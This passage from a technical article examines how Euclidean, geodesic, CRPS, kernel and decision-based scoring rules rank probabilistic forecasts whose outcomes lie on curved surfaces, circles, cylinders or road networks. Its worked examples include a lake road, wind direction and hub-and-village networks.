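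The simulated surfaces of Biswas and colleagues are also nearly flat at the scale of the forecast errors. The paraboloid is most curved at the bottom, but even there, for two points 0.2 apart on opposite sides, the distance along the surface is only about 0.7% longer than the straight-line distance. A Euclidean score is therefore unlikely to have put a clearly worse method ahead in these experiments.

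For demographic rates, then, the evaluator's choice of units and series affects the ranking of forecasts much more than whether distance is measured in a straight line or along the surface.

### Units and derived series

A change of units can reverse the Euclidean ranking in the lake example, as it did for the canton forecasts earlier. Suppose the two coordinates were different quantities, and the evaluator switched the second to a unit half as large, doubling its values. The circle becomes an ellipse, and the expected Euclidean scores become 2.04 for A and 1.90 for B. B now scores better, although the forecasts and outcomes have not changed. The new ranking happens to match the road ranking, but the change of unit was not intended to measure distance along the road.

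The choice of series has a similar effect, as in the earlier example of two cantons and their total. A redundant series, one that the others determine, can also be a rate. Suppose the outcome for a canton is 10 thousand immigrants, a foreign population of 50 thousand and a rate of 200 immigrants per thousand foreign residents. Forecast C is (11, 50, 220) and forecast D is (11.5, 57.5, 200). Both are coherent and consist of a single scenario, so each forecast's energy score is its Euclidean distance to the outcome.

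| Series included | Forecast C | Forecast D | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two counts | 1.00 | 7.65 | C |
| The two counts and the rate per thousand | 20.02 | 7.65 | D |
| All three, each divided by a typical error (1, 2 and 20) | 1.41 | 4.04 | C |

C is much closer on the counts, while D gets the rate exactly right. Adding the rate reverses the ranking, even though it adds no information about a coherent forecast, whose rate follows from its counts. All three versions of the score are strictly proper for coherent forecasts.

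Measuring distance along the surface doesn't solve this problem. The two counts alone can take any pair of values, so they form a flat plane, and distance along it equals Euclidean distance. Including the rate places the same forecasts on a curved surface. D is still 7.65 from the outcome along that surface, because the rate stays at 200 along the straight line between them, but C is at least 20.02 away. Including the rate therefore reverses the geodesic ranking, as it does the Euclidean one. The evaluator's choice of series and units determines how curved the surface is.

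Scoring redundant series also counts the same mistake more than once. If a forecaster overstates the number of immigrants in one Swiss canton, the error also appears in that canton's rate, the national number of immigrants and the national rate. An error in a canton's foreign population likewise affects four series. Including all these series is a choice to give such errors more weight, which may be what a statistics office wants if it publishes them all.

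### Why the CRPS has the same limit

The relative CRPS, which Biswas and colleagues use for their real data, avoids the problem of units, but it doesn't account for distance along a curved surface because each CRPS measures error as a difference in one coordinate.

In the lake example, the evaluator can treat the east–west and north–south coordinates as two series. These are the expected CRPS values in kilometers:

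| Series | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| East–west position | 0.617 | 0.863 | 0.72 |
| North–south position | 0.986 | 0.879 | 1.12 |

The geometric mean of the two ratios is 0.90, so with B as the base forecast, A appears 10% better. This is a slightly larger advantage than under the energy score, even though A's road score is three and a half times B's. Doubling the numbers in the north–south series would leave the 0.90 unchanged, so A has the better relative CRPS here whatever the units.

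Like the earlier forecasts for two cantons, a forecast on the road can have the right distribution for each coordinate and still be wrong. Suppose the snow will instead block the road at 60 or 240 degrees, with equal chance, and a forecaster gives 120 and 300 degrees a 50% chance each. This forecast gets the same CRPS on each coordinate as the true distribution would, but the snow cannot block the road at either of the forecast positions.

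The energy score and the road score both detect this error. The expected energy score is 0.866, compared with 0.500 for the truth, and the expected road score is 1.309, compared with 0.785. A check for coherence would miss the error, because both positions are on the road.

The CRPS has an advantage over the energy score when errors in each series cause separate losses. An official concerned with errors in each canton's count can weight each canton's CRPS by how much its errors matter, and has little use for a Euclidean distance across all the cantons. But if a crew has to drive around a lake, no weights on the two coordinates can give the length of the road.

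### Where the warning comes from

The first version of the paper by Biswas and colleagues, from April 2026, warned at the end that scores based on Euclidean distance might give misleading results on curved surfaces. It cited Nespoli and colleagues, who support the point with the snowfall example. The revised version omits the warning. Its conclusions still mention geodesic distance, but only for choosing a single coherent forecast from a distribution. The lake road example proves that a reversal is possible, so the omission doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

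In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026) propose a score that combines the accuracy of forecasts, measured by a weighted energy score, with their stability, meaning how little the forecasts for a given date change as the date approaches. In a remark, they similarly warn that Euclidean distance may not match the geometry of quantities such as wind direction, which lie on a circle. They note that an evaluator can use distance along the circle instead, as long as the new distance meets the negative-type condition, which they state holds for circles and spheres.

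In their example, Euclidean distance treats directions of 359 and 1 degrees as far apart. This happens only if the evaluator records each direction as a number of degrees and subtracts, which gives 358. If the evaluator instead records each direction as a point on a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance is 0.035, the same as the distance along the circle to three decimals. The error therefore comes from a poor choice of coordinates, not from a straight line cutting across a curve. On the lake road, by contrast, subtracting the angles gives the correct driving distance and the straight-line distance is misleading.

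Ma and colleagues don't test the remark. Their experiments use 414 hourly series from a forecasting competition, and the values in these series are not confined to a circle or any other curved surface.

The projection experiments by Girolimetto et al. and Nespoli et al. vary the curvature but measure error only by straight-line distance, so they cannot show whether another distance would have ranked the forecasts differently.

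In these papers, the evidence that Euclidean scores can rank forecasts wrongly consists of one illustration and two cautionary remarks, none of which includes a measured reversal in ranking. Tools for measuring such reversals are becoming available. For example, the description of Nespoli and colleagues' software on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a geodesic score for comparing distributions on curved spaces and an interactive example.

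A convincing test would need a surface that bends noticeably over the range of typical forecast errors, and a known true distribution from which to simulate outcomes. Researchers would then produce imperfect forecasts with ordinary methods, rank them by Euclidean and geodesic scores, and compare both rankings with the losses from decisions based on each forecast. Marcotte and colleagues did something similar for other scores in their solar power study.

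Such a test would also show how common reversals are. The reversal in the lake example requires both a long detour and forecasts that put their probability far from the outcome. If forecasters' usual errors are a few degrees of the circle, straight-line and road distances will almost always give the same ranking.

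## Scores built on distance along the surface, and other replacements

An obvious repair for the lake road is to keep the formula of the energy score and replace straight-line distance with geodesic distance g:

geodesic energy score = E g(X, y) − ½ E g(X, X′)

This score is proper if and only if g meets the negative-type condition. Whether it does depends on the shape of the surface, and loops cause most failures.

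Distance along the surface is defined only between points on the surface, and incoherent points lie off it. An incoherent base forecast therefore has no geodesic score, so a relative geodesic score needs a coherent base, such as the bottom-up forecast.

### Open curves and networks without loops

On any curve with two ends, as on the lake road, the geodesic energy score is the CRPS of the position along the curve, so it is strictly proper if the position has a finite mean.

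A similar result holds for a road network without loops, such as a hub with one road to each of three villages. Cutting a road at any point splits the network in two. The distance between two places is the total length of road where a cut would separate them, just as the distance between two numbers is the length of the interval of thresholds between them. The score is therefore the integral of (p − o)² over all cut points, where p is the forecast probability of one part and o is 1 if the outcome falls in that part and 0 otherwise. It is strictly proper because the probabilities on each side of every cut determine the whole distribution.

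### Wind direction

Directions wrap around at 360 degrees. In *The Continuous Ranked Probability Score for Circular Variables*, Grimit, Gneiting and colleagues (2006) therefore replace the absolute difference in the distance form of the CRPS with the angle between two directions, which is at most 180 degrees. They call the result the circular CRPS. For a forecast of a single direction, it is the angle between the forecast and the outcome.

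One requirement for a score on wind direction is that a forecast giving every direction the same probability should get the same score wherever the wind comes from. The ordinary CRPS of the compass bearing fails this requirement, because it gives that forecast 120 degrees when the wind is from due north (bearing 0) and 30 degrees when it is from due south. The circular CRPS always gives it 45 degrees, or π/4 radians.

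Grimit and colleagues prove that the circular CRPS is proper, but it is not strictly proper. Suppose the wind in a valley is equally likely to come from the north or the south. The table compares the true forecast with two wrong ones. The straight-line score treats each direction as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the last column uses the square root of the angle in radians as the distance.

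| Forecast | Circular CRPS | Straight-line energy score | Square root of the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| North or south (the truth) | 45° | 0.500 | 0.443 |
| Every direction equally likely | 45° | 0.637 | 0.591 |
| East or west | 45° | 0.914 | 0.810 |

The circular CRPS gives all three forecasts a score of 45 degrees for every possible outcome, so it could not distinguish them with any amount of data, whereas the straight-line score ranks them correctly.

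*Strong Negative Type in Spheres* (Lyons, 2020) uses a formula for spheres that explains the tie. On the circle, the angle between two directions is proportional to the share of all half-circles that contain the first direction but not the second. The circular CRPS is therefore π times the average of (p − o)² over all half-circles, where p is the forecast probability of the half-circle and o is 1 if it contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. Every half-circle contains exactly one of two opposite directions, except those that end at them. Because all three forecasts give opposite directions equal probability, they give each half-circle a probability of one half, and the score is π × ¼.

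Ties also occur when the wind has a prevailing direction. Suppose the true chances are 60% north, 20% east and 20% west. A forecast of 80% north and 20% south gets the same score as the true distribution for every outcome, because it only replaces 20% each on east and west with 20% each on north and south, another pair of opposite directions. The two forecasts would be very different to someone deciding which side of a factory to evacuate.

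Lyons proves that such ties require the true distribution to give probability to opposite directions. If all possible directions lie within one half of the compass, no other forecast ties with the truth. Two different forecasts from the von Mises family, the circular counterpart of the normal distribution, also cannot tie, because the score depends on the average direction vector, which determines a von Mises distribution.

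Grimit and colleagues used von Mises forecasts to evaluate 361 days of wind forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, up to 48 hours ahead. They compared forecasts that took their spread from that day's ensemble with forecasts that took it from the errors of the ensemble's average over the whole evaluation period. The forecasts based on those errors scored better, which suggests that the ensembles did not yet predict how uncertain each day was. But the errors included those from the days being scored, which gave these forecasts some advantage.

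The evaluator can remove the ties by raising the angle to a power between 0 and 1, such as the square root in the table. Lyons notes that any such power of a distance that meets the negative-type condition gives a strictly proper score.

### Spheres, hyperbolic space and cylinders

Lyons's formula works on a sphere with hemispheres in place of half-circles. The score is proper, and two forecasts tie if every hemisphere has the same probability under both. For example, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the Earth ties with one that gives the North and South Poles a 50% chance each. Both score about 5,000 kilometers for every outcome. The score is strictly proper if all possible outcomes lie within one open hemisphere, so the ties should not affect a forecast of where a storm will be tomorrow.

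Hyperbolic space curves like a saddle, by the same amount everywhere. Lyons (2014) proved in *Hyperbolic Space Has Strong Negative Type* that this space has the property that makes the geodesic score strictly proper. The theorem does not cover the saddle-shaped surface for the immigration rate, because that surface's curvature varies from place to place.

Venet (2016), in *Nonexistence of fractional Brownian fields indexed by cylinders*, states that every space has a largest power to which its distance can be raised and still satisfy the negative-type condition. Any smaller positive power also satisfies it.

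| Space | Largest workable power | Score with plain geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Flat plane | 2 | Strictly proper |
| Real hyperbolic space | 1 | Strictly proper |
| Circle or sphere | 1 | Proper, but not strictly |
| Ellipsoid that is not a sphere | Below 1 | Improper |
| Cylinder | 0 | Improper |

An evaluator who models the Earth as slightly flattened, which is more accurate than a sphere, loses the guarantee that the score is proper for forecasts over the whole globe. The flattening is only about 0.3%, so any resulting ranking errors are probably tiny.

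The result for cylinders is Venet's own, and it is more serious. A cylinder describes one circular quantity together with one ordinary quantity, such as wind direction and temperature. Suppose an evaluator counts an error of 90 degrees in direction as equal to an error of 10 °C, and combines the two by Pythagoras' theorem. The wind will come from the north or the south, and the temperature will be 10 or 20 °C, with all four combinations equally likely. A forecaster gets the temperatures right but expects an east or west wind. These are the expected scores, with 90 degrees as the unit:

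| Distance | True forecast | East or west |
|---|---|---|
| Geodesic | 0.655 | 0.553 |
| Geodesic to the power 0.75 | 0.564 | 0.585 |
| Straight line through the cylinder | 0.487 | 0.636 |

With geodesic distance, the wrong forecast scores better than the true one. Raising the distance to the power 0.75 corrects the order in this example, but Venet proves that for every positive power, a wrong forecast can score better than the true one. The proof uses many points on several parallel circles, with neighboring points belonging alternately to the two distributions, and it works for a cylinder of any height.

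The problem comes from the loop around the cylinder, not from curvature. A cylinder is a rolled-up flat sheet, so any small patch of it has the same distances as the plane. Venet extends the result to other products of two spaces that contain a shortest closed loop, and to one surface of revolution.

The evaluator could instead define the distance as the angle between wind directions plus the temperature difference. The resulting score is the circular CRPS plus the CRPS, which is proper but does not depend on whether the forecast pairs warm days with south winds. Using the square root of that distance gives a strictly proper score, by Lyons's result on powers.

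### A network where the true forecast loses

Suppose 1-kilometer roads connect each of two hubs to each of three villages. There are no other roads, so the hubs are 2 kilometers apart by road, and so are any two villages. Snow will block one village, chosen at random.

The true forecast gives each village a chance of one third. A draw from it is 4/3 kilometers from the outcome on average, because it matches the right village a third of the time and is 2 kilometers away otherwise. Two draws from the forecast are also 4/3 kilometers apart on average, so the expected score is 4/3 − ½ × 4/3 ≈ 0.667.

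Another forecaster gives each hub a 50% chance, although the snow can't block a hub. Both hubs are exactly 1 kilometer from every village, and two draws from this forecast are 1 kilometer apart on average, so the score is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.500. This impossible forecast scores 25% better than the true one. A model trained on this score would learn to forecast the hubs.

This could not happen with straight-line distances. If two villages are 2 kilometers apart, a point 1 kilometer from each must be halfway between them, and no point is halfway between all three pairs of villages. With only one hub, the network has no loops and the problem disappears. A forecast that names that hub scores 1, because a single point has no spread to subtract.

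Raising every distance to the power 0.75 leaves 1 kilometer unchanged and turns 2 kilometers into 1.682:

| Distance | Truth (a random village) | A random hub |
|---|---|---|
| Kilometers by road | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Kilometers by road, to the power 0.75 | 0.561 | 0.580 |

For these five places, any power below about 0.777 gives a strictly proper score. This result doesn't cover outcomes partway along a road, which would need a separate check.

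#### Checking a distance on a computer

An evaluator with a finite list of places can test the negative-type condition from the table of distances between them. *Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* (2025) states the condition correctly in this form, though its formula for the energy score omits the spread term.

To run the test, the evaluator subtracts each row's and each column's average from the table, adds back the overall average, and calculates the eigenvalues. For the score to be proper, the largest one must not be positive. For the hubs and villages it is 0.4, so the score is improper. One eigenvalue is always zero, and with the power 0.75 the others are all negative.

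The same test works for scenarios on a curved constraint surface, although the geodesic distance between each pair may have to be found numerically. A positive eigenvalue proves that the score is improper. If no eigenvalue is positive, the score is proper for distributions on the points in the table, but it may still be improper for distributions that include other points on the surface.

#### The price of a smaller power

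For any finite list of places, the table of distances passes the test when the distances are raised to some positive power. As the power approaches zero, every distance between different places approaches 1, and a table with equal distances always passes.

But a smaller power also reduces the influence of distance. With the power 0.75, an error of 16 kilometers counts 8 times as much as an error of 1 kilometer, and with the power 0.1 it counts only 1.3 times as much. As the power approaches zero, the score becomes half the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of the places, a version of the Brier score that treats a near miss like any other miss. An evaluator who switched to road distance because long detours are expensive would lose much of the benefit of switching by using a small power.

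### Kernel scores

Another approach starts from a measure of similarity instead of distance. A kernel k(x, y) is large if x and y are similar, and it gives the score

½ E k(X, X′) − E k(X, y) + ½ k(y, y)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast and makes a perfect forecast score zero. The score is proper if k is positive definite, meaning the sum of aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative for any points xᵢ and numbers aᵢ. If aᵢ is the difference between the forecast and true probabilities of point xᵢ, half this sum is the excess score. The energy score has the same structure.

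A natural choice is the kernel k = exp(−g/ℓ), where g is geodesic distance and ℓ is a length the evaluator chooses. This kernel is positive definite for every ℓ only if g meets the negative-type condition, so it works on a sphere but not on a cylinder. The bell-shaped version, exp(−g²/ℓ²), is positive definite for every ℓ only if g² meets the same condition. Venet cites a result by Istas that g² fails the condition on any smooth curved space with positive curvature at even one point.

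A kernel based on random movement avoids these problems. Let k(x, y) be the probability that a walker who starts at x and moves at random along the network is at y after a fixed time. If the walker is equally likely to use a road in either direction, this kernel is positive definite on any network. This is because k(x, y) equals the probability of going from x to z in half the time, multiplied by the probability of going from y to z in half the time, summed over all places z. It is therefore the dot product of two lists of probabilities, one for each starting point. The equivalent for a curved surface is the heat kernel, which describes how heat spreads from a point.

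In the network of hubs and villages, suppose the walker leaves along each available road at an average rate of once an hour. If the walk lasts half an hour, the expected score is 0.123 for the true forecast and 0.157 for the forecast of a random hub, so the score ranks the two forecasts correctly. The score is strictly proper for these five places.

The evaluator has to choose the time. At half an hour the wrong forecast scores 28% worse than the truth, but at two hours it scores only 0.3% worse, because by then the walker could be almost anywhere. At very short times, all misses get almost the same score. The score also has no natural unit, so an official can't read it as kilometers or people. Calculating the kernel is easy for a network of a few thousand places but impractical for a surface in the 81 dimensions of the Swiss immigration data, unless the surface has a special structure.

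### Rescaling and unrolling

The evaluator can also keep straight-line distance but change the coordinates. The simplest way is to divide each series by a typical error. More generally, the evaluator can multiply the vector of errors by a fixed matrix, so that errors in certain combinations of series count more. The energy score stays strictly proper if the matrix is invertible. Gneiting and Raftery list further options. For example, with three or more quantities, one can replace the square root of the sum of squared errors with the αth root of the sum of the absolute errors raised to the power α. The score remains proper for α between 1 and 2, but not above 2.

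Ma and colleagues weight the errors inside the energy score by lead time, because some decisions require earlier forecasts than others. A person can decide about an umbrella at the last minute, but the organizer of an outdoor event needs to know much earlier. Studies of curved constraint surfaces have made less use of weighting. For example, Nespoli and colleagues include a weight matrix in their definition of projection but set it to the identity, which weights all errors equally.

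Rescaling the coordinates cannot turn straight-line distance into road distance. On the lake road, the two ends are 1 kilometer apart in a straight line. The points at 60 and 240 degrees are 2 kilometers apart, on a line parallel to the first. Multiplying the coordinates by any matrix stretches parallel lines by the same factor, so the ends stay half as far apart as the other two points, although by road they are 1.67 times as far apart.

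A nonlinear change of coordinates can do better. Replacing the two coordinates with position along the road straightens the road, and the energy score of the new coordinate is the road score. This works whenever the evaluator can flatten the whole surface without changing the geodesic distances. No flat map of a sphere preserves all distances, so the method can't be exact for forecasts on the globe.

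### Animal movements on the globe

*MOVEBENCH* (Kay, Bar and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for forecasting a wild animal's location 1 hour, 12 hours, 1 day and 7 days ahead. Its data contain 2.6 million GPS locations from over 800 animals of 110 species.

Although the data cover the whole globe, the main score is the ordinary energy score with straight-line distance on a flat plane. Kay and colleagues calculate it on a grid of 101 by 101 cells around the animal's starting point. The environmental data on the grid use an azimuthal equidistant map projection, which preserves distances from that point but stretches distances at right angles to the line from it.

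The stretching is small for most animals. In one dataset of long-distance migrants, the average 7-day move was about 1,150 kilometers, and the map stretches crosswise distances by about 0.5% that far from its center. The two best methods for these animals differed by 3.8% in a test on later movements of the same individuals. The stretching reaches about 4% at 3,000 kilometers, so the Earth's curvature could affect close comparisons only for the longest journeys.

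Barriers may matter more than the curvature of the surface. The benchmark includes elephant seals, which cannot cross a peninsula in a straight line. A forecast on the wrong side of the land can have a small Euclidean error even though the seal would have to swim a long way around to reach it. Kay and colleagues describe wildlife movement as unconstrained in space, and their score does not account for such detours.

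The benchmark also shows why the spread term matters. The forecast that the animal would not move had the lowest expected straight-line error, but its energy score was usually worse than those of methods that spread probability over several possible destinations. Kay and colleagues divide each dataset's energy score by that of the no-movement forecast to get a relative energy score. They then take the arithmetic mean over datasets, which favors the no-movement forecast.

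Waghmare and Ziegel cite work on proper scores for other unusual outcomes, including points on spheres and general curved manifolds, whole trajectories, and point processes, which are random sets of points such as the locations of earthquakes.

### Scores based on decisions

Suppose an official has to choose an action a before the outcome y is known, and c(a, y) is the resulting cost. Given a forecast F, the official chooses the action a_F with the lowest expected cost according to F. The decision-based score is the cost that follows:

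S(F, y) = c(a_F, y)

The average drives of the crew on the lake road were scores of this kind.

This score is always proper. If G is the true distribution, a_G has the lowest expected cost under G, so no forecast can lead to a better action. If several actions tie, the official needs a fixed rule for choosing among them.

But it is seldom strictly proper, because forecasts that lead to the same action get the same score. In the network of hubs and villages, suppose a road crew can wait at any of the five places and must then drive to the blocked village. A second official can leave a load of salt at one place in advance and chooses the place most likely to be blocked.

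| Forecast | Crew's average drive (km) | Chance that the salt is in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Each village one third (the truth) | 1.00 | 33% |
| One particular hub, with certainty | 1.00 | 0% |
| One particular village, with certainty | 1.33 | 33% |

Forecasting a hub is as good as knowing the truth for deciding where the crew should wait, because a hub is the best place to wait anyway, but it is useless for the salt decision. Forecasting a single village is as good as knowing the truth for the salt decision, but it makes the crew drive a third more. Gneiting and Raftery call the score for the salt decision the zero-one score.

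Combining the scores from many decisions can produce a strictly proper score. Suppose protecting against an event costs q, and failing to protect costs 1 if the event happens. An official who forecasts probability p protects if p is above q. At q = 0.3, forecasts of 0.4 and 0.9 lead to the same action and get the same score. But averaging the cost over all q between 0 and 1 gives ½(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, plus a term that doesn't depend on p. This is equivalent to the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that proper scores for yes/no events correspond to different weightings of q, and are strictly proper if every interval of q has some weight. The logarithmic score weights q by 1/(q(1 − q)), which emphasizes decisions where protection is either very cheap or almost as expensive as the loss.

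The CRPS does the same for a single quantity, since it averages the quantile loss over all ratios between the harm from a missing bed and the harm from an empty one. An official who knows the actual ratio can use the quantile loss at the matching level. This measures the relevant harm better than the CRPS does, but it ignores errors elsewhere in the distribution.

An evaluator who wants both properties can add a small multiple of a strictly proper score to the decision-based score. The sum is strictly proper, and if the multiple is small enough, the extra term mostly breaks ties.

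Decision-based scores have practical drawbacks too. The evaluator needs to know the costs and find the best action for every forecast, which can be a large calculation for something like a network of power plants. Two methods get different scores only on dates when they lead to different actions, so comparing them may need more data. If there are only a few possible actions, the score also jumps as the forecast changes, which makes it hard to train a model on. A ranking for one user may not hold for another, as with the crew and the salt. A statistics office that publishes forecasts for thousands of unknown users can't write down their costs, so a general score such as the CRPS or the energy score is more practical for it.
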